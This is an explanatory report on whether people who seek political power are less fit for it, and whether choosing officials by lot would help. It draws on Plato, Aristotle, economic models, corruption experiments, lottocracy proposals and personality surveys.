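# Do power-seekers select themselves into power, and would choosing by lot prevent it?

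## What the claim says, and what a draw by lot can change

Selection by lot, or sortition, means filling a post or a panel by a random draw from a defined set of people. Athens chose most of its officials this way in the fifth century BC, and courts in common-law countries still choose jurors by lot. Governments have recently started using it again. Ireland's randomly selected Citizens' Assembly helped lead to the legalisation of abortion in 2018, and in 2019 the German-speaking community of Belgium founded a permanent chamber chosen by lot.

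People defend choosing by lot because it gives everyone the same chance of a say, and because a large enough panel will resemble the public it comes from. This report concerns another reason, the character of those who rule. Plato held that a city does best when its rulers are the least eager to rule. Present-day advocates propose lot as a remedy, since eagerness can't help anyone gain power if nobody can put themselves forward. Econlib's *Can We Pick Better Leaders?* notes that random choice would give leaders who are no worse than the population at large, which doesn't mean they would be good.

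### From a population to a post

Whether a lottery delivers even that much depends on the pool, the set of people whose names go into the draw. The pool can be everyone, only volunteers, or only those who passed some test. Self-selection is the difference between the people who put themselves forward and the population they come from. Screening is any step at which somebody else accepts some candidates and rejects others, such as voters at an election, a party drawing up its list, an employer interviewing applicants or an examiner marking papers. In partly random selection, organisers screen the candidates first and then draw the winner by lot from those who passed.

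Modern panels are rarely drawn from everyone. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, describe the usual procedure. Organisers write to a random sample of the public, then draw the panel from the recipients who opt in, often with quotas for characteristics such as gender and age. Practitioners put the acceptance rate, the share of people who agree to serve, at between 2 and 5%. If everyone agreed, each member of a population of *n* would have a *k*/*n* chance of a seat on a panel of *k*, and a group that made up a tenth of the population would on average make up a tenth of the panel. Neither is guaranteed when some kinds of people agree more often than others, even though the letters go out at random.

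### Four claims in one

"The wrong people get power" runs together at least four claims:

- Unfit people come forward more often than fit ones.
- Voters, parties and employers favour the unfit among those who come forward.
- Winning a contest makes people worse.
- Holding power makes people worse.

Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt concerns only the last of these. In *Corruptible*, a book based on more than 500 interviews with powerful people, the political scientist Brian Klaas adds that power attracts the corruptible and that the rest of us choose leaders for irrational reasons. *Does Power Corrupt or are the Corruptible Attracted to Power?* (2022), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, quotes Klaas on the attraction of power: "Maybe those who most want power are the least suited to hold it."

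Why would the unsuited want it more? One answer comes from economics and needs no assumption about lust for power. Caselli and Morelli (2004), in *Bad politicians*, built a model in which each citizen compares office with private life. Office is worth π to whoever holds it, counting pay and prestige together, and running for it costs φ. An able citizen earns *k* in private life and a less able one earns 1, with *k* greater than 1. If two such citizens look equally good to voters, they have the same chance *P* of winning. The able one runs only if

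*P*(π − *k*) ≥ φ,

and the less able one only if

*P*(π − 1) ≥ φ.

The second condition is easier to meet, because the less able citizen gives up less income to take office. Suppose that office is worth 3, the able citizen earns 2, the less able citizen earns 1, a campaign costs 0.75 and the chance of winning is one half. Before campaign costs, the able citizen would gain 0.5 on average, which is less than the cost of the campaign, and so doesn't run. The less able citizen would gain 1, and so runs. Honesty instead affects what a citizen gets from office, which is worth more to a dishonest official because they take bribes as well as a salary.

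In this model, voters may know exactly how good the candidates are and still elect poor ones, because no better ones stood. Self-selection can therefore do damage even where screening works well. But voters also prefer able candidates and can partly recognise them, and if the legitimate rewards of office are high enough, able citizens do run and tend to win. Caselli and Morelli show when self-selection would be harmful, but not that it is harmful in any actual country, and their model supports better rewards as a remedy at least as much as it supports a lottery.

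The evidence that selectors favour the unfit concerns how candidates look. Klaas describes an experiment in which children saw pairs of faces, the winner and runner-up of a French election, and picked a captain for an imaginary ship. Most picked the winner, and adults did much the same. In other simulations, people told to imagine a war or a famine became more likely to choose bigger, stronger men. These results suggest that voters respond to traits that have little to do with governing, and so screen candidates poorly. They would show that voters prefer bad candidates only if the faces and physiques that win also went with bad character or poor judgement.

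### Which of the four a lottery can reach

A draw removes self-selection only if it covers everyone and nobody declines. If either condition fails, who ends up on the panel again depends partly on who wanted to be there.

Choosing by lot deals more easily with biased selectors, since a pure lottery has no selectors. But it also removes useful screening. If voters recognise ability some of the time, as Caselli and Morelli assume, a draw makes no use of their judgement. This may be part of why Klaas, by Econlib's account, thinks sortition is impractical for choosing officials and would use it for an advisory board instead.

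A lottery also removes the contest, so if winning one makes people worse, a draw should help. The best-known support for that idea, a set of experiments that Schurr and Ritov published in 2016, has not held up. In those experiments, students who had beaten an opponent at a test of skill then claimed more money than they should have in an unrelated dice game, while students who had won by luck did not. Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2022), in *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?*, judged the original experiments too small and repeated the main one with 259 students, using trained accomplices to fix who won. Everyone then rolled two dice in private and took 25 pence per spot, so honest players would average 175 pence. Winners took an average of 213 pence, losers 204, and students who had not competed 203. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance, and a second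 experiment, run online, found no effect of winning either.

Applying for a role may matter more than winning it. In *Gender differences in dishonesty when leaders make decisions*, Grosch, Müller and colleagues (2025) compared drawing leaders from volunteers with drawing them from everyone. Each leader reported a die roll that set the pay for a team of three. Men who had earlier misreported a roll for their own gain were more likely to volunteer. Women misreported more often for the team than they had for themselves, but the increase was statistically clear only when they could apply for the role. The samples were small, and Grosch and colleagues advise caution about differences they did not find.

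A lottery can't stop power itself from corrupting people, because whoever is chosen still holds the power. The best demonstration is an experiment that chose leaders by lot. Officials known to be corrupt might have been corrupt before they sought office, so Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, appointed 162 leaders at random from 478 business students and let them divide real money. Every leader could take extra money at a greater cost to the group. In the simplest version, 50 more points for the leader meant 60 fewer for the follower. Leaders with one follower and three options took extra money 39% of the time. The figure was 61% with three followers, and 78% with three followers and a fourth option that let the leader take even more.

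In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked the students what a responsible leader should do, and hardly any named the selfish option. Yet among the leaders who had rejected it, 81% of those who then received more power later chose it at least once, compared with 53% of those whose power stayed the same.

It is less clear how much of this is a change in the person. A fourth option that pays three times as much is a larger temptation, and somebody who takes it may have been willing all along. Leading Blog's *Corruptible* (2022), a review of Klaas's book, describes his similar worry about real office-holders. Power can look more corrupting than it is because leaders sometimes have only bad options, and because some were always crooked and have become better at it. Leaders also have more chances to do harm than other people, and more people watching them. None of this makes a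 lottery more useful against corruption, though, because a leader chosen at random meets the same temptations. Limits on what leaders can do, and somebody to check on them, are more obvious remedies.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the pool. The numbers are invented.

In a hypothetical population of 10,000, 1,000 people are unfit for office. The unfit are five times as likely to volunteer, with 10% of them coming forward compared with 2% of the fit. That gives 100 unfit volunteers and 180 fit ones, so 36% of the volunteers are unfit. Any volunteering rates with the same five-to-one ratio would give the same percentage. On average, 10% of the people drawn by lot from the whole population would be unfit, compared with 36% of those drawn from the volunteers, because drawing by lot doesn't change who volunteered.

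Now screen the volunteers with a test that passes 40% of the unfit and 90% of the fit. Forty unfit candidates and 162 fit ones remain, and the unfit share falls to about 20%. That is a real improvement, but still twice the share in the population. To get down to 10%, the test would have to pass the unfit at one fifth of the rate of the fit, which here means 18% against 90%. The rule is general: a screen has to be as lopsided against the unfit as volunteering was in their favour. In terms of odds,

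odds of unfit to fit among those left = odds in the population × ratio of volunteering rates × ratio of pass rates,

or 1/9 × 5 × 4/9, which comes to 20 unfit for every 81 fit.

Partly random selection from these volunteers also gives 20% unfit. The draw at the end gives a better result than letting people make the final choice only if those people lean towards the unfit, and a worse one if they lean towards the fit. If the same test were applied to the whole population, before a draw that nobody may refuse, under 5% of those selected would be unfit.

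If people can refuse after being drawn, and the unfit accept five times as often as the fit, a draw from everyone produces a group that is 36% unfit, the same as a call for volunteers. Including the test lowers this to 20%. Self-selection has the same effect on the result whether it happens before the draw or after it.

The size of the body matters too. A single post filled by lot from everyone has a one in ten chance of going to an unfit person, with no other members to balance them. On a panel of twelve, there is a 72% chance of at least one unfit member, but only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of an unfit majority. If 36% of the pool is unfit, the chance of an unfit majority rises to about 1 in 11.

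Statisticians can partly correct for refusals. Flanigan and colleagues estimate each volunteer's probability of agreeing to take part, *q*, and then choose volunteers in proportion to 1/*q*, so that people of a kind that rarely accepts have a better chance of being chosen when they do. If the unfit accept five times as often as others, and the estimates are perfect, this would bring the unfit back to 10%. But the estimates come from recorded features such as age, gender and education. Dishonesty isn't recorded, so the method can correct for it only to the extent that it correlates with features that are.

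The result in the example depends on three quantities: how much more often the unfit volunteer, how well actual screens catch them, and how much more often they accept when drawn. Their real values can only come from evidence. If the unfit volunteer no more often than anyone else, the character-based case for a lottery loses its main support, and a decent test applied to volunteers would work better than an unscreened draw.

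### Unfit in what way?

"Unfit" has so far meant at least three things. An official may be incompetent, dishonest or domineering, and researchers measure these separately. They may measure competence by earnings or test scores, and honesty by a dice game or a questionnaire such as the HEXACO, a six-factor personality inventory with a scale for honesty and humility. To measure how domineering someone is, they often use the Dark Triad traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy).

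A result for one may not hold for the others. Ambitious people could be both more domineering and more competent than average, in which case a draw from everyone would select people who are less domineering but also less competent. An examination can screen out a good deal of incompetence, but a dishonest candidate may pass it easily. In the second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, leaders who scored high on honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of additional power.

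Caselli and Morelli study competence and honesty in politicians, and describe a case in which voters may have to choose between the two. When office pays badly, citizens who are both competent and honest have the most reason to stay away, and voters may be left with candidates who have only one of these qualities. Any gain in average honesty then comes with some loss of competence.

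## The argument from Plato to present-day advocates of lot

### Plato's reluctant rulers

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates makes the argument in reply to a cynic called Thrasymachus, who has claimed that rulers look after their subjects the way shepherds fatten sheep for the table. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, *The Republic of Plato*, Thrasymachus also says that a just man in office neglects his own affairs, gets nothing out of the public and loses friends by refusing them unlawful favours, while an unjust man gains on every count. Caselli and Morelli built the same incentive into their model by making office worth more to someone who takes bribes.

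Socrates replies that every craft benefits the people it serves. Medicine gives health to the patient, and the doctor earns a living from it only because he also practises the separate craft of getting paid. Ruling likewise benefits the ruled, so nobody will do it without wages, which can be money, honour or a penalty for refusing. Good people won't rule for money, because that would make them look like hirelings or thieves, and they won't rule for honour, because they aren't ambitious. They rule to avoid the penalty, which is being ruled by somebody worse. Socrates concludes that in a city of good men, people would compete to stay out of office as hard as they now compete to get in.

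On this account, decent people do sometimes put themselves forward, namely when they expect somebody worse to rule otherwise. But they do so only if they can't leave the job to someone at least as good, and where there are several good people, each can hope that another will do it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that serving costs each of *n* good people an amount *c*, and that each loses a larger amount *L* if none of them serves. They decide separately and all reason alike. Each then stays at home with a probability *q* at which serving and staying at home are equally attractive:

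*c* = *L* × *q*^(*n* − 1).

The chance that nobody comes forward is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*L*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). If the burden of serving is a quarter of the harm from bad government, that chance is about 6% with two good people and 21% with ten. So worse people may end up in charge of a city with plenty of good ones. Drawing lots among the good people would solve this by settling who serves, but somebody would first have to identify them.

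Socrates returns to the subject in Book VII, after comparing ordinary people to prisoners who watch shadows in a cave. Philosophers have climbed out into the light and would rather stay there. He would make them go back down and take turns governing, because they owe the city for educating them to do so. He says a city is governed best when its rulers are "most reluctant to govern", and worst when they are most eager.

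His reason is that people who enter public life poor and hungry for private gain will fight over office, and their fighting ruins both them and the city. He compares people who love ruling to rival lovers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* sets out the theory of character behind this argument, in which reason rules some people, who love wisdom, while others live for victory and honour or for profit. In Plato's view, the wrong part of the soul rules anyone who wants office for the honour or the money.

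### Compulsion instead of chance

Plato's remedy is to train people for government, give them a life they prefer to governing, and then compel them to govern. He doesn't recommend a lottery. His rulers are reluctant because they have something better to do, and their reluctance isn't a qualification in itself. He thinks the uneducated would rule badly too.

If good people never want to rule, then anyone who wants to rule isn't good. It doesn't follow that anyone who doesn't want to rule is good, because people also avoid office out of laziness, fear or lack of interest. And a draw from the whole population doesn't exclude people who want to rule, who are chosen in proportion to their numbers.

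Plato treats filling offices by lot as a mark of democracy, which he ranks just above tyranny. He says democracy begins when the poor defeat their opponents, kill or banish some of them, and share power equally among everyone left. He complains that democracy gives the same to equals and unequals and disregards what a statesman ought to have studied. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates remarks that nobody gets good at draughts by playing it as a pastime, and that soldiering is harder than draughts.

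The best-known ancient attack on the lot is attributed to Socrates by his accuser, whose charge Xenophon reports in *Memorabilia*. The accuser said that Socrates made his companions despise the laws by calling it foolish to appoint officials by lot. Socrates reportedly argued that nobody would choose a pilot, a builder or a flute player that way, although their mistakes do far less harm than a statesman's. The *Dissoi logoi*, a Greek text from about the end of the fifth century BC quoted by Equality by Lot (2014), makes a similar comparison with household slaves. Nobody assigns their tasks by lot, which could leave the driver cooking and the cook driving the team. Some four centuries later, the Jewish philosopher Philo of Alexandria made the same point with doctors and pilots, in a passage that appears in Equality by Lot's *Philo Judaeus advises against sortition*. He added that a draw shows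 good luck, not virtue, and that many unworthy men had gained office by it.

The comparison with pilots is a strong objection to choosing people by lot for skilled work, but it also applies to elections, since passengers don't vote for a pilot either. Xenophon's Socrates seems to have seen this. According to *Socrates δημοτικός*, a study of his attitude to the Athenian elites, he distinguished people who know how to rule from people who hold office by vote or by lot. The Athenians partly accepted the objection. *Elections in the Ancient World* notes that they elected their generals and finance officials but chose most other officials by lot.

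Most surviving ancient commentary comes from critics of democracy. In the discussion under the Philo post on Equality by Lot, Yoram Gat says he knows of no explicit defence of the lot from antiquity. Another participant points to short passages in Herodotus and Euripides that praise it, and attributes the lack of fuller defences to the loss of nearly everything democratic thinkers wrote. It is therefore hard to know what the lot's defenders thought about ambitious men.

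### Aristotle on people who ask for office

Aristotle comes closer to the modern claim in a passage of the *Politics* about the Spartan council of elders. Men who wanted a seat had to canvass for it. Aristotle objects that only an ambitious man would ask, and that ambition and avarice cause more crimes than almost any other passion. Canvassing therefore fills the council with men who have a dangerous trait. Jowett's and William Ellis's translations agree on both points, though Ellis's wording of the second is that most deliberate crimes arise from ambition and avarice.

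But Aristotle's remedy is again compulsion, with the city appointing the worthiest man whether or not he wants the job. That requires someone who can tell who is worthiest, and an official who can do that doesn't need a lottery. Drawing lots makes sense as a remedy for ambition mainly to people who don't trust anyone to pick the worthy.

In the same chapter, Aristotle discusses Sparta's five ephors, who supervised even the kings. They came from the whole citizen body, and he calls them "any chance persons". He considers the method of choosing them childish but doesn't say that it was by lot. Many ephors were very poor and therefore open to bribes, and some who took bribes had recently done their best to ruin the state. The elders, who had canvassed for their seats, took bribes as well. Aristotle thus reports corruption both among men who had sought office and among men he regards as more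 or less random. He wanted written rules to bind the ephors and somebody to hold the elders to account.

Aristotle makes a related point about Carthage, where the highest offices were for sale. He argues that people who have paid for a post will want their money back, and that it is absurd to expect a poor but honest man to be tempted by gain and a worse man who has spent heavily not to be. In this case the cost of winning office is partly responsible for the corruption, as it might be in a modern election with expensive campaigns. Choosing by lot would remove that cost.

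Heraea, a town in Arcadia, is the only city in the *Politics* that adopted the lot because of how people won elections. Aristotle gives it a single clause in a list of constitutions that changed without a revolution. In Jowett's translation, Heraea switched to the lot because the electors kept choosing "their own partisans". In another translation, which appears in The Historian's Hut's *Ancient Heraea's Chance Battle Against Bribery* (2024), it switched because the winners were the men who had solicited votes. The second version is closer to the Greek word, which refers to people who canvass or intrigue for office. The Historian's Hut takes this to mean that candidates bought votes, but Aristotle doesn't mention bribes. He also doesn't say whether Heraea got better officials afterwards, so the passage shows only that a Greek city thought of the remedy.

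### What present-day advocates rest their case on

The American philosopher Alexander Guerrero has developed the fullest modern proposal, in a 2014 article, *Against Elections*, and a 2024 book, *Lottocracy*. Lottocracy is a system in which members of law-making bodies are chosen by lot instead of elected. *Lottocracy as Democracy* (Jakobi, 2023), a doctoral thesis on Guerrero's proposal, describes the design. Many legislatures replace a single parliament, each covering one subject, such as health or agriculture, with 300 members drawn at random. A third of the members are replaced each year. Members work full time for high pay, and Guerrero assumes a civic culture in which most people accept when their name comes up, whereas far fewer accept invitations to modern panels.

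Guerrero's reasons concern uninformed voters and the influence of industry, and have little to do with the character of people who want power. In an essay for *Aeon*, which the Equality by Lot post *Alexander Guerrero* quotes at length, he argues roughly as follows. Elections make representatives accountable only if voters can monitor and judge what they do. Voters can't, because they don't know what their representatives are doing, don't understand the details of complex issues and often can't tell whether a policy has helped them. Industries with a lot at stake do pay attention, so they get the policies they want and ensure that only candidates who suit them can win and keep office.

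Guerrero calls the result capture. By his definition, which Jakobi quotes, officials are captured when they use their position to advance the interests of the powerful at the expense of responsive or good policy. This is broader than the usual meaning, in which an industry controls its regulator. A lottery prevents the powerful from deciding who holds office. Guerrero also expects it to make bribery easier to detect, because members who never have to raise campaign money have no innocent reason to accept money.

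This argument is about who chooses among the candidates. It would hold even if every candidate were decent, as long as industries could choose which of them had a chance, but well-informed voters would defeat it, however much the candidates loved power.

Other advocates have other reasons:

- The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *Open Democracy* (2020), relies mainly on equal access to power and on the value of having many different perspectives in the room. In *Politics Without Politicians* (2026) she argues that ordinary citizens could take over from professional politicians.
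- David Van Reybrouck, the Belgian author of *Against Elections*, objects to elections themselves. In a passage that Jakobi quotes, he asks why anyone designing a system today would have people mark names on a list after months of restless commercial news coverage.
- The economists Bruno Frey and Margit Osterloh come nearest to an argument from character. They favour partly random selection, and hold that it would restrain the overconfidence of people who win contests and attract able people who avoid them.

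Yoram Gat gives another reason in the discussion under Equality by Lot's post on Guerrero. He says that in a large country only members of a small elite can become well known enough to win, so voters have no good alternative and re-elect politicians they dislike. If voters' ignorance were the main problem, he argues, politicians would fool the public and be popular. Caselli and Morelli's model also has a shortage of good candidates, but there the cause is forgone income instead of the need to be well known.

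In the same discussion, Terry Bouricius, a socialist who served in the Vermont legislature and now supports sortition, says that most of his colleagues served for the honour of it, as public recognition of their success. He did not think they had bad intentions. He criticises how elections made him behave. He gave most of his speeches to expose the other parties before the next vote, with no hope of persuading anyone present. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that elections can do harm even when they do not attract bad people.

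The claim that power-seekers are unfit is more prominent in popular writing, such as Klaas's *Corruptible*, than in the main theoretical defences of lottocracy. Guerrero's case depends little on whether ambitious people are worse than others, and evidence that they are would not establish it.

### The power-seeking argument, step by step

Put as a series of premises, the argument from character runs like this:

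1. People who seek a post are, on average, less fit to hold it than the population they come from.
2. Voters, parties and employers don't make up the difference, so the people who win posts are still less fit than average.
3. A draw from the whole population, with few refusals, produces office-holders of average fitness.
4. People drawn by lot work as hard and behave as well in office as equally fit people who won a contest.
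5. Therefore a draw fills posts better than a contest does.

Plato and Aristotle support the first premise by reasoning about motives, and neither could measure it. Their reasoning is stronger for people who seek money than for people who seek honour, since someone may want recognition and also be good at the job. Aristotle says only that ambition is a common motive for crime, and most ambitious people may still commit none. Volunteers also include people with a cause, such as Bouricius, and the decent people in Book I of Plato's *Republic* who dread being ruled by someone worse.

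Even if the first premise is true, the argument depends mostly on the second. A lottery produces an average person rather than Plato's able but reluctant ruler, because it doesn't select for ability. It therefore improves matters only if the power-seekers whom others choose, and not just those who come forward, are worse than average.

A simple model shows how much screening this takes. Measure fitness in standard deviations (SD), a unit of spread, with the population average at zero. Volunteers average *s* below that. A selector picks the most impressive of *n* volunteers, and *r* is the correlation between how impressive people look and how fit they are. If both follow a bell curve with the usual spread, the person chosen has an average fitness of

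−*s* + *r* × *e*,

where *e* is how far the most impressive of *n* people stands above the average, about 0.56 SD for two people, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

Suppose, for illustration, that volunteers are 0.3 SD less fit than the population. With two candidates, the selector needs a correlation of about 0.53 to get back to the population average. With five candidates, 0.26 is enough, and with ten, about 0.2. An employer with many applicants can therefore judge them rather badly and still do better than a lottery, while voters choosing between two candidates have to judge quite well, though parties may already have done some useful screening. If selectors are attracted to the wrong traits, *r* is negative, the winner is worse than the average volunteer, and adding candidates makes the result worse still.

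Peter Stone, a political theorist who wrote a book on lotteries called *The Luck of the Draw*, argues that a lottery keeps bad reasons out of a decision, such as bribes, favouritism and a handsome face, but also keeps out good ones. It is attractive where bad reasons have more influence than good ones, or where the remaining candidates are equally suitable, so there is no good reason to prefer one. Partly random selection tries to use the good reasons first, then draws lots among the remaining candidates.

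The third premise fails if many people refuse to serve, or if there is only one post and the draw goes badly. An old objection, in the second half of the *Dissoi logoi* passage, is that the lot may fall on people who hate democracy and would destroy it. That risk is small in an assembly of 300 but serious when choosing a chief of police. In the premise's favour, people can become fitter for office after they are drawn. Guerrero gives each legislature one subject so that its members, who start with an average citizen's knowledge, have time to learn it. Elected representatives have to deal with every subject while also travelling and raising money.

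The fourth premise concerns incentives, which can outweigh character. Let *a* stand for the improvement in conduct, measured on the same scale, that comes from having wanted the job and hoping to keep it. The lottery then gives better government only if

*s* > *r* × *e* + *a*.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether *a* is large, and whether it is even positive.

### Can a constitution put ambition to use?

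*The Federalist*, a set of essays from 1787 and 1788 in defence of the proposed American constitution, assumes that ambitious people will hold office. In number 51, James Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Each branch of government would have the means to resist the others, and its members would use them to protect their own position. In number 57 he relied on ambition again, arguing that a representative who enjoys the honour of office will try to please the voters who can re-elect him.

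Alexander Hamilton went further in number 72, where he argued against limiting presidents to one term. He called the love of fame "the ruling passion of the noblest minds", and thought it leads people to take on long and difficult projects if they can expect to finish them. He also argued that a greedy president who hopes to stay in office has a reason to hold back, while one who knows he must leave on a fixed date will be tempted to take what he can before then. Everyone who serves a single term by lot is in the position Hamilton feared. A draw from the whole population would select fewer greedy people than a contest if the power-seeking argument is right, but those it did select would have less reason to restrain themselves.

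Plato and Madison agree that people who love power will fight each other for it. Plato expects the fight to ruin the city, while Madison expects it to protect the city, given the right institutions. They disagree mainly about whether anything makes the rivals' private interests coincide with the public's.

Guerrero argues that ambition keeps representatives honest only to the extent that someone notices what they do and rewards them for the right things. If voters mostly can't, ambitious politicians will serve whoever pays for their campaigns, or concentrate on projects they can claim credit for before the next election. He thinks this is why elected governments neglect slow-moving problems. His argument is weaker against Madison's other mechanism, in which courts, legislatures and executives watch one another, because these rivals are much better informed than voters. A lottocracy would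 need a substitute for that rivalry, such as auditors, courts or a second panel that can reject the first one's proposals.

### Will people who didn't want the job do it?

Reluctant rulers may also be lazy. Plato avoids this problem by choosing people who know how much depends on good government and who fear what would happen if somebody worse took over. A person chosen by lot has neither their training nor their motive. If that person refuses, another random person takes the place, so Plato's penalty for refusing, which is being ruled by somebody worse, has no force.

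The usual answer, which Guerrero also gives, is high pay. It should raise the acceptance rate and make people feel that they owe something in return. But Plato objected that wages attract people who care about wages. A large salary would make a seat most attractive to people who earn little in private life, and if taking the seat is voluntary, this would bring back some of the self-selection that a lottery was supposed to remove. Compulsory service would prevent that, but it would include people who really don't want to be there. A salary paid simply for turning up also doesn't reward effort.

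Members of a drawn assembly do have one strong reason to work, because each member's vote matters. If an issue is so evenly balanced that the other members of a 300-person assembly might as well toss coins, one member's vote decides the result about once in 22 times. In an electorate of a million, under the same assumption, one vote decides the result about once in 1,250 times. Both probabilities fall quickly when opinion leans one way, but a member still has far more reason than a voter to find out what a bill would do. This supports Guerrero's expectation that people who ignore politics as voters would study it as legislators.

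But a lottery should be compared with electing representatives, who have as much influence over each vote as a member chosen by lot would. Elected representatives also want to keep their jobs, and Bouricius's recollections bear on whether this makes them work harder at governing or only at campaigning. Effort aimed at the next election counts for little if the public gets nothing from it.

### Nobody can vote them out

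The political theorists Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati object in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024) that the public can't remove legislators chosen by lot. Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick, and separately Lachlan Umbers, have made versions of the same objection. Under a common definition of accountability, which Jakobi takes as her starting point, one party must be obliged to act on behalf of another, and the other must have some power to reward or punish them for how they do it. People drawn for a single term may feel this obligation, but voters can't punish them in the usual way, by electing somebody else.

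Aristotle thought this power essential. He says that Solon, the Athenian reformer, gave the people the right to elect officials and hold them to account, and that without it they would have been slaves and enemies of the government. A lottery removes the election, but officials can still be held to account. A city can audit them when they leave, prosecute them for bribery and make them explain their decisions in public. None of these measures penalizes an honest member who votes for a policy that most people hate.

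One reply is that a large panel doesn't need to fear the public in order to act as the public would. Jakobi cites the philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between representatives who track what their constituents think, as an elected politician does by watching the polls, and representatives whose own opinions indicate what their constituents would think, as those of a random sample of citizens do. With 300 members drawn from everyone, the share who hold some opinion will usually be within six percentage points of its share in the population. But members learn and deliberate after the draw, and may come to disagree with the public. Guerrero welcomes this, since he wants members to be better-informed versions of the public. Lafont and Urbinati see it as part of the problem, because everyone else then has to accept decisions by people they didn't choose, can't replace and may no longer agree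 with. The reply doesn't work for a single post, since one random person indicates almost nothing about a whole population.

Guerrero also replies that elections provide little accountability in practice. He is right that critics should compare a lottery with elections as they are. Yet weak accountability may still prevent the worst conduct, since voters who can't assess an energy policy can recognise a famine or a stolen fortune. A lottery would also remove the need for campaign money, but powerful interests have other ways to get what they want. Sparta's ephors didn't need campaign money and were still open to bribes. As a participant in the discussion under Equality by Lot's post points out, lobbyists would target an assembly that can write laws as soon as its members were known.

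The accountability objection and the power-seeking argument complicate each other, because the threat of losing an election works only on people who want to stay in office, and Plato's reluctant ruler would be glad to leave. Elections therefore discipline politicians through the same eagerness for office that Plato distrusted. A system that kept eager people out would need other rewards and punishments, even if it still held elections.

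Governments have mostly avoided the choice by letting an assembly chosen by lot advise and an elected parliament decide. Jakobi calls this the gold standard so far for making an assembly's decisions legitimate, because voters can still punish the politicians who accept or reject its advice. She also points out that politicians have ignored or vetoed many recommendations, and that voters have rejected others in referendums. An assembly that needs the approval of elected politicians loses much of its independence from parties and lobbyists, and the people who sought power still make the final decision.

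## Surveys of who wants political office

Plato and Aristotle could only reason about whether people who seek office are less fit for it than others. In the past ten years, psychologists and political scientists have tested this with questionnaires about personality and interest in running for office.

Most of these surveys measure nascent political ambition, a person's stated interest in ever running for office, before they have tried to run. Researchers usually ask whether the person has ever thought about running and how qualified they feel. Even someone who once idly thought of standing for the local council can count as ambitious.

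### Measuring dark traits and honesty

The Dark Triad traits are Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) and psychopathy (a lack of empathy and remorse). Everyone has these traits to some degree, and a high score isn't a diagnosis. In one popular test, nicknamed the "dirty dozen", people mark how far they agree with four statements for each trait.

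The six traits in the HEXACO personality model are honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. The last five resemble the traits in the Big Five, an older and more widely used model that has no counterpart to honesty-humility. Honesty-humility combines sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. Low scorers are comfortable manipulating people and bending rules, feel entitled to more than others, and want money and status.

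The three dark traits share a core that is close to low honesty-humility, so studies using either measure address much the same question. *Too honest and humble to run for office?* (Van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which honesty-humility was the only trait consistently linked to less cheating.

### Wanting to run and being asked

Their own study is the newest and broadest on the subject. Between February and May 2022, they surveyed 11,610 people in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland, with 1,942 to 2,745 in each country. The respondents were volunteers from a commercial online panel, though the study's authors describe the samples as nationally representative. Quotas and weights made the samples resemble each country's electorate in age, gender, education and party choice, but they may still differ from it in honesty.

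Respondents rated 24 statements, four for each HEXACO trait, from 1 to 7. They also said whether they had thought about running, whether they felt at least somewhat qualified, whether anyone had asked them to run, and whether they had ever run. Van de Wardt and colleagues estimated how each answer varied with honesty-humility, holding constant the other five traits, gender, age, income, education, political interest and a few other characteristics.

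| Outcome | Lowest possible honesty-humility | Highest possible honesty-humility | Fall across the middle half of scores (4.5 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has thought about running | 38% | 13% | 6 points |
| Feels qualified | 65% | 29% | 9 points |
| Someone has asked them to run | 14% | 6% | 2 points |
| Has run | 21% | 2% | 3 points |

Honesty-humility was negatively related to all four outcomes. Women were 7 points less likely than men to have thought about running, and the gap between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of honesty-humility was nearly as large. The links with having thought about running and with having run were statistically clear in all five countries. The link with invitations was less certain. Few people had received one (64 in Canada), and the result was clear in four of the five countries only with a method designed for rare events.

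Van de Wardt and colleagues had thought the result for invitations could go either way. Parties have reason to look for honest candidates, since voters say they prefer politicians who are more honest and humble than themselves. But recruiters might mistake immodesty for confidence, or take a lack of scruple as a sign that somebody can handle politics. The results fit the second possibility better, but they don't show that recruiters prefer dishonest people. People who want office may make sure the local party knows it, and recruiters may then approach whoever seems keen.

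The gap in invitations is somewhat smaller, in relative terms, than the gap in interest, which is roughly what one would expect if recruiters follow interest and pay little attention to honesty. The gap in invitations may be underestimated, because only people who had never run answered that question, and many candidates presumably ran because somebody asked them.

The power-seeking argument would work even if recruiters were indifferent, because it requires only that selectors don't correct for who comes forward. But an invitation is an early step, and a party can still reject the person or voters can choose somebody else. The survey didn't cover which office people ran for or whether they won.

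### How much likelier is a low scorer?

Hardly anyone scores 1 or 7, so the contrast between 38% and 13% exaggerates the difference between ordinary people. The study's statistical model makes it possible to estimate the figures in between. In a logistic model, the logarithm of the odds changes by the same amount with every point on the scale:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × *H*,

where *p* is the chance of having thought about running and *H* is the honesty-humility score. If *p* is 38% at *H* = 1 and 13% at *H* = 7, then *b* is about 0.24. That puts *p* at about 21% for someone who scores 4.5 and 16% for someone who scores 6, close to the 6-point fall in the table. A person a quarter of the way up the distribution is therefore about a third more likely to have considered office than a person three quarters of the way up.

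These estimates define "unfit" as the bottom tenth of the population for honesty-humility and assume that scores follow a bell curve. The unfit are about one and a half times as likely as everyone else to have thought about running for office, and a little over twice as likely to say they have run. They therefore make up about 14% of the people who have considered office and about 20% of those who say they have run. If they were five times as likely as everyone else to be in the pool, they would make up 36% of it.

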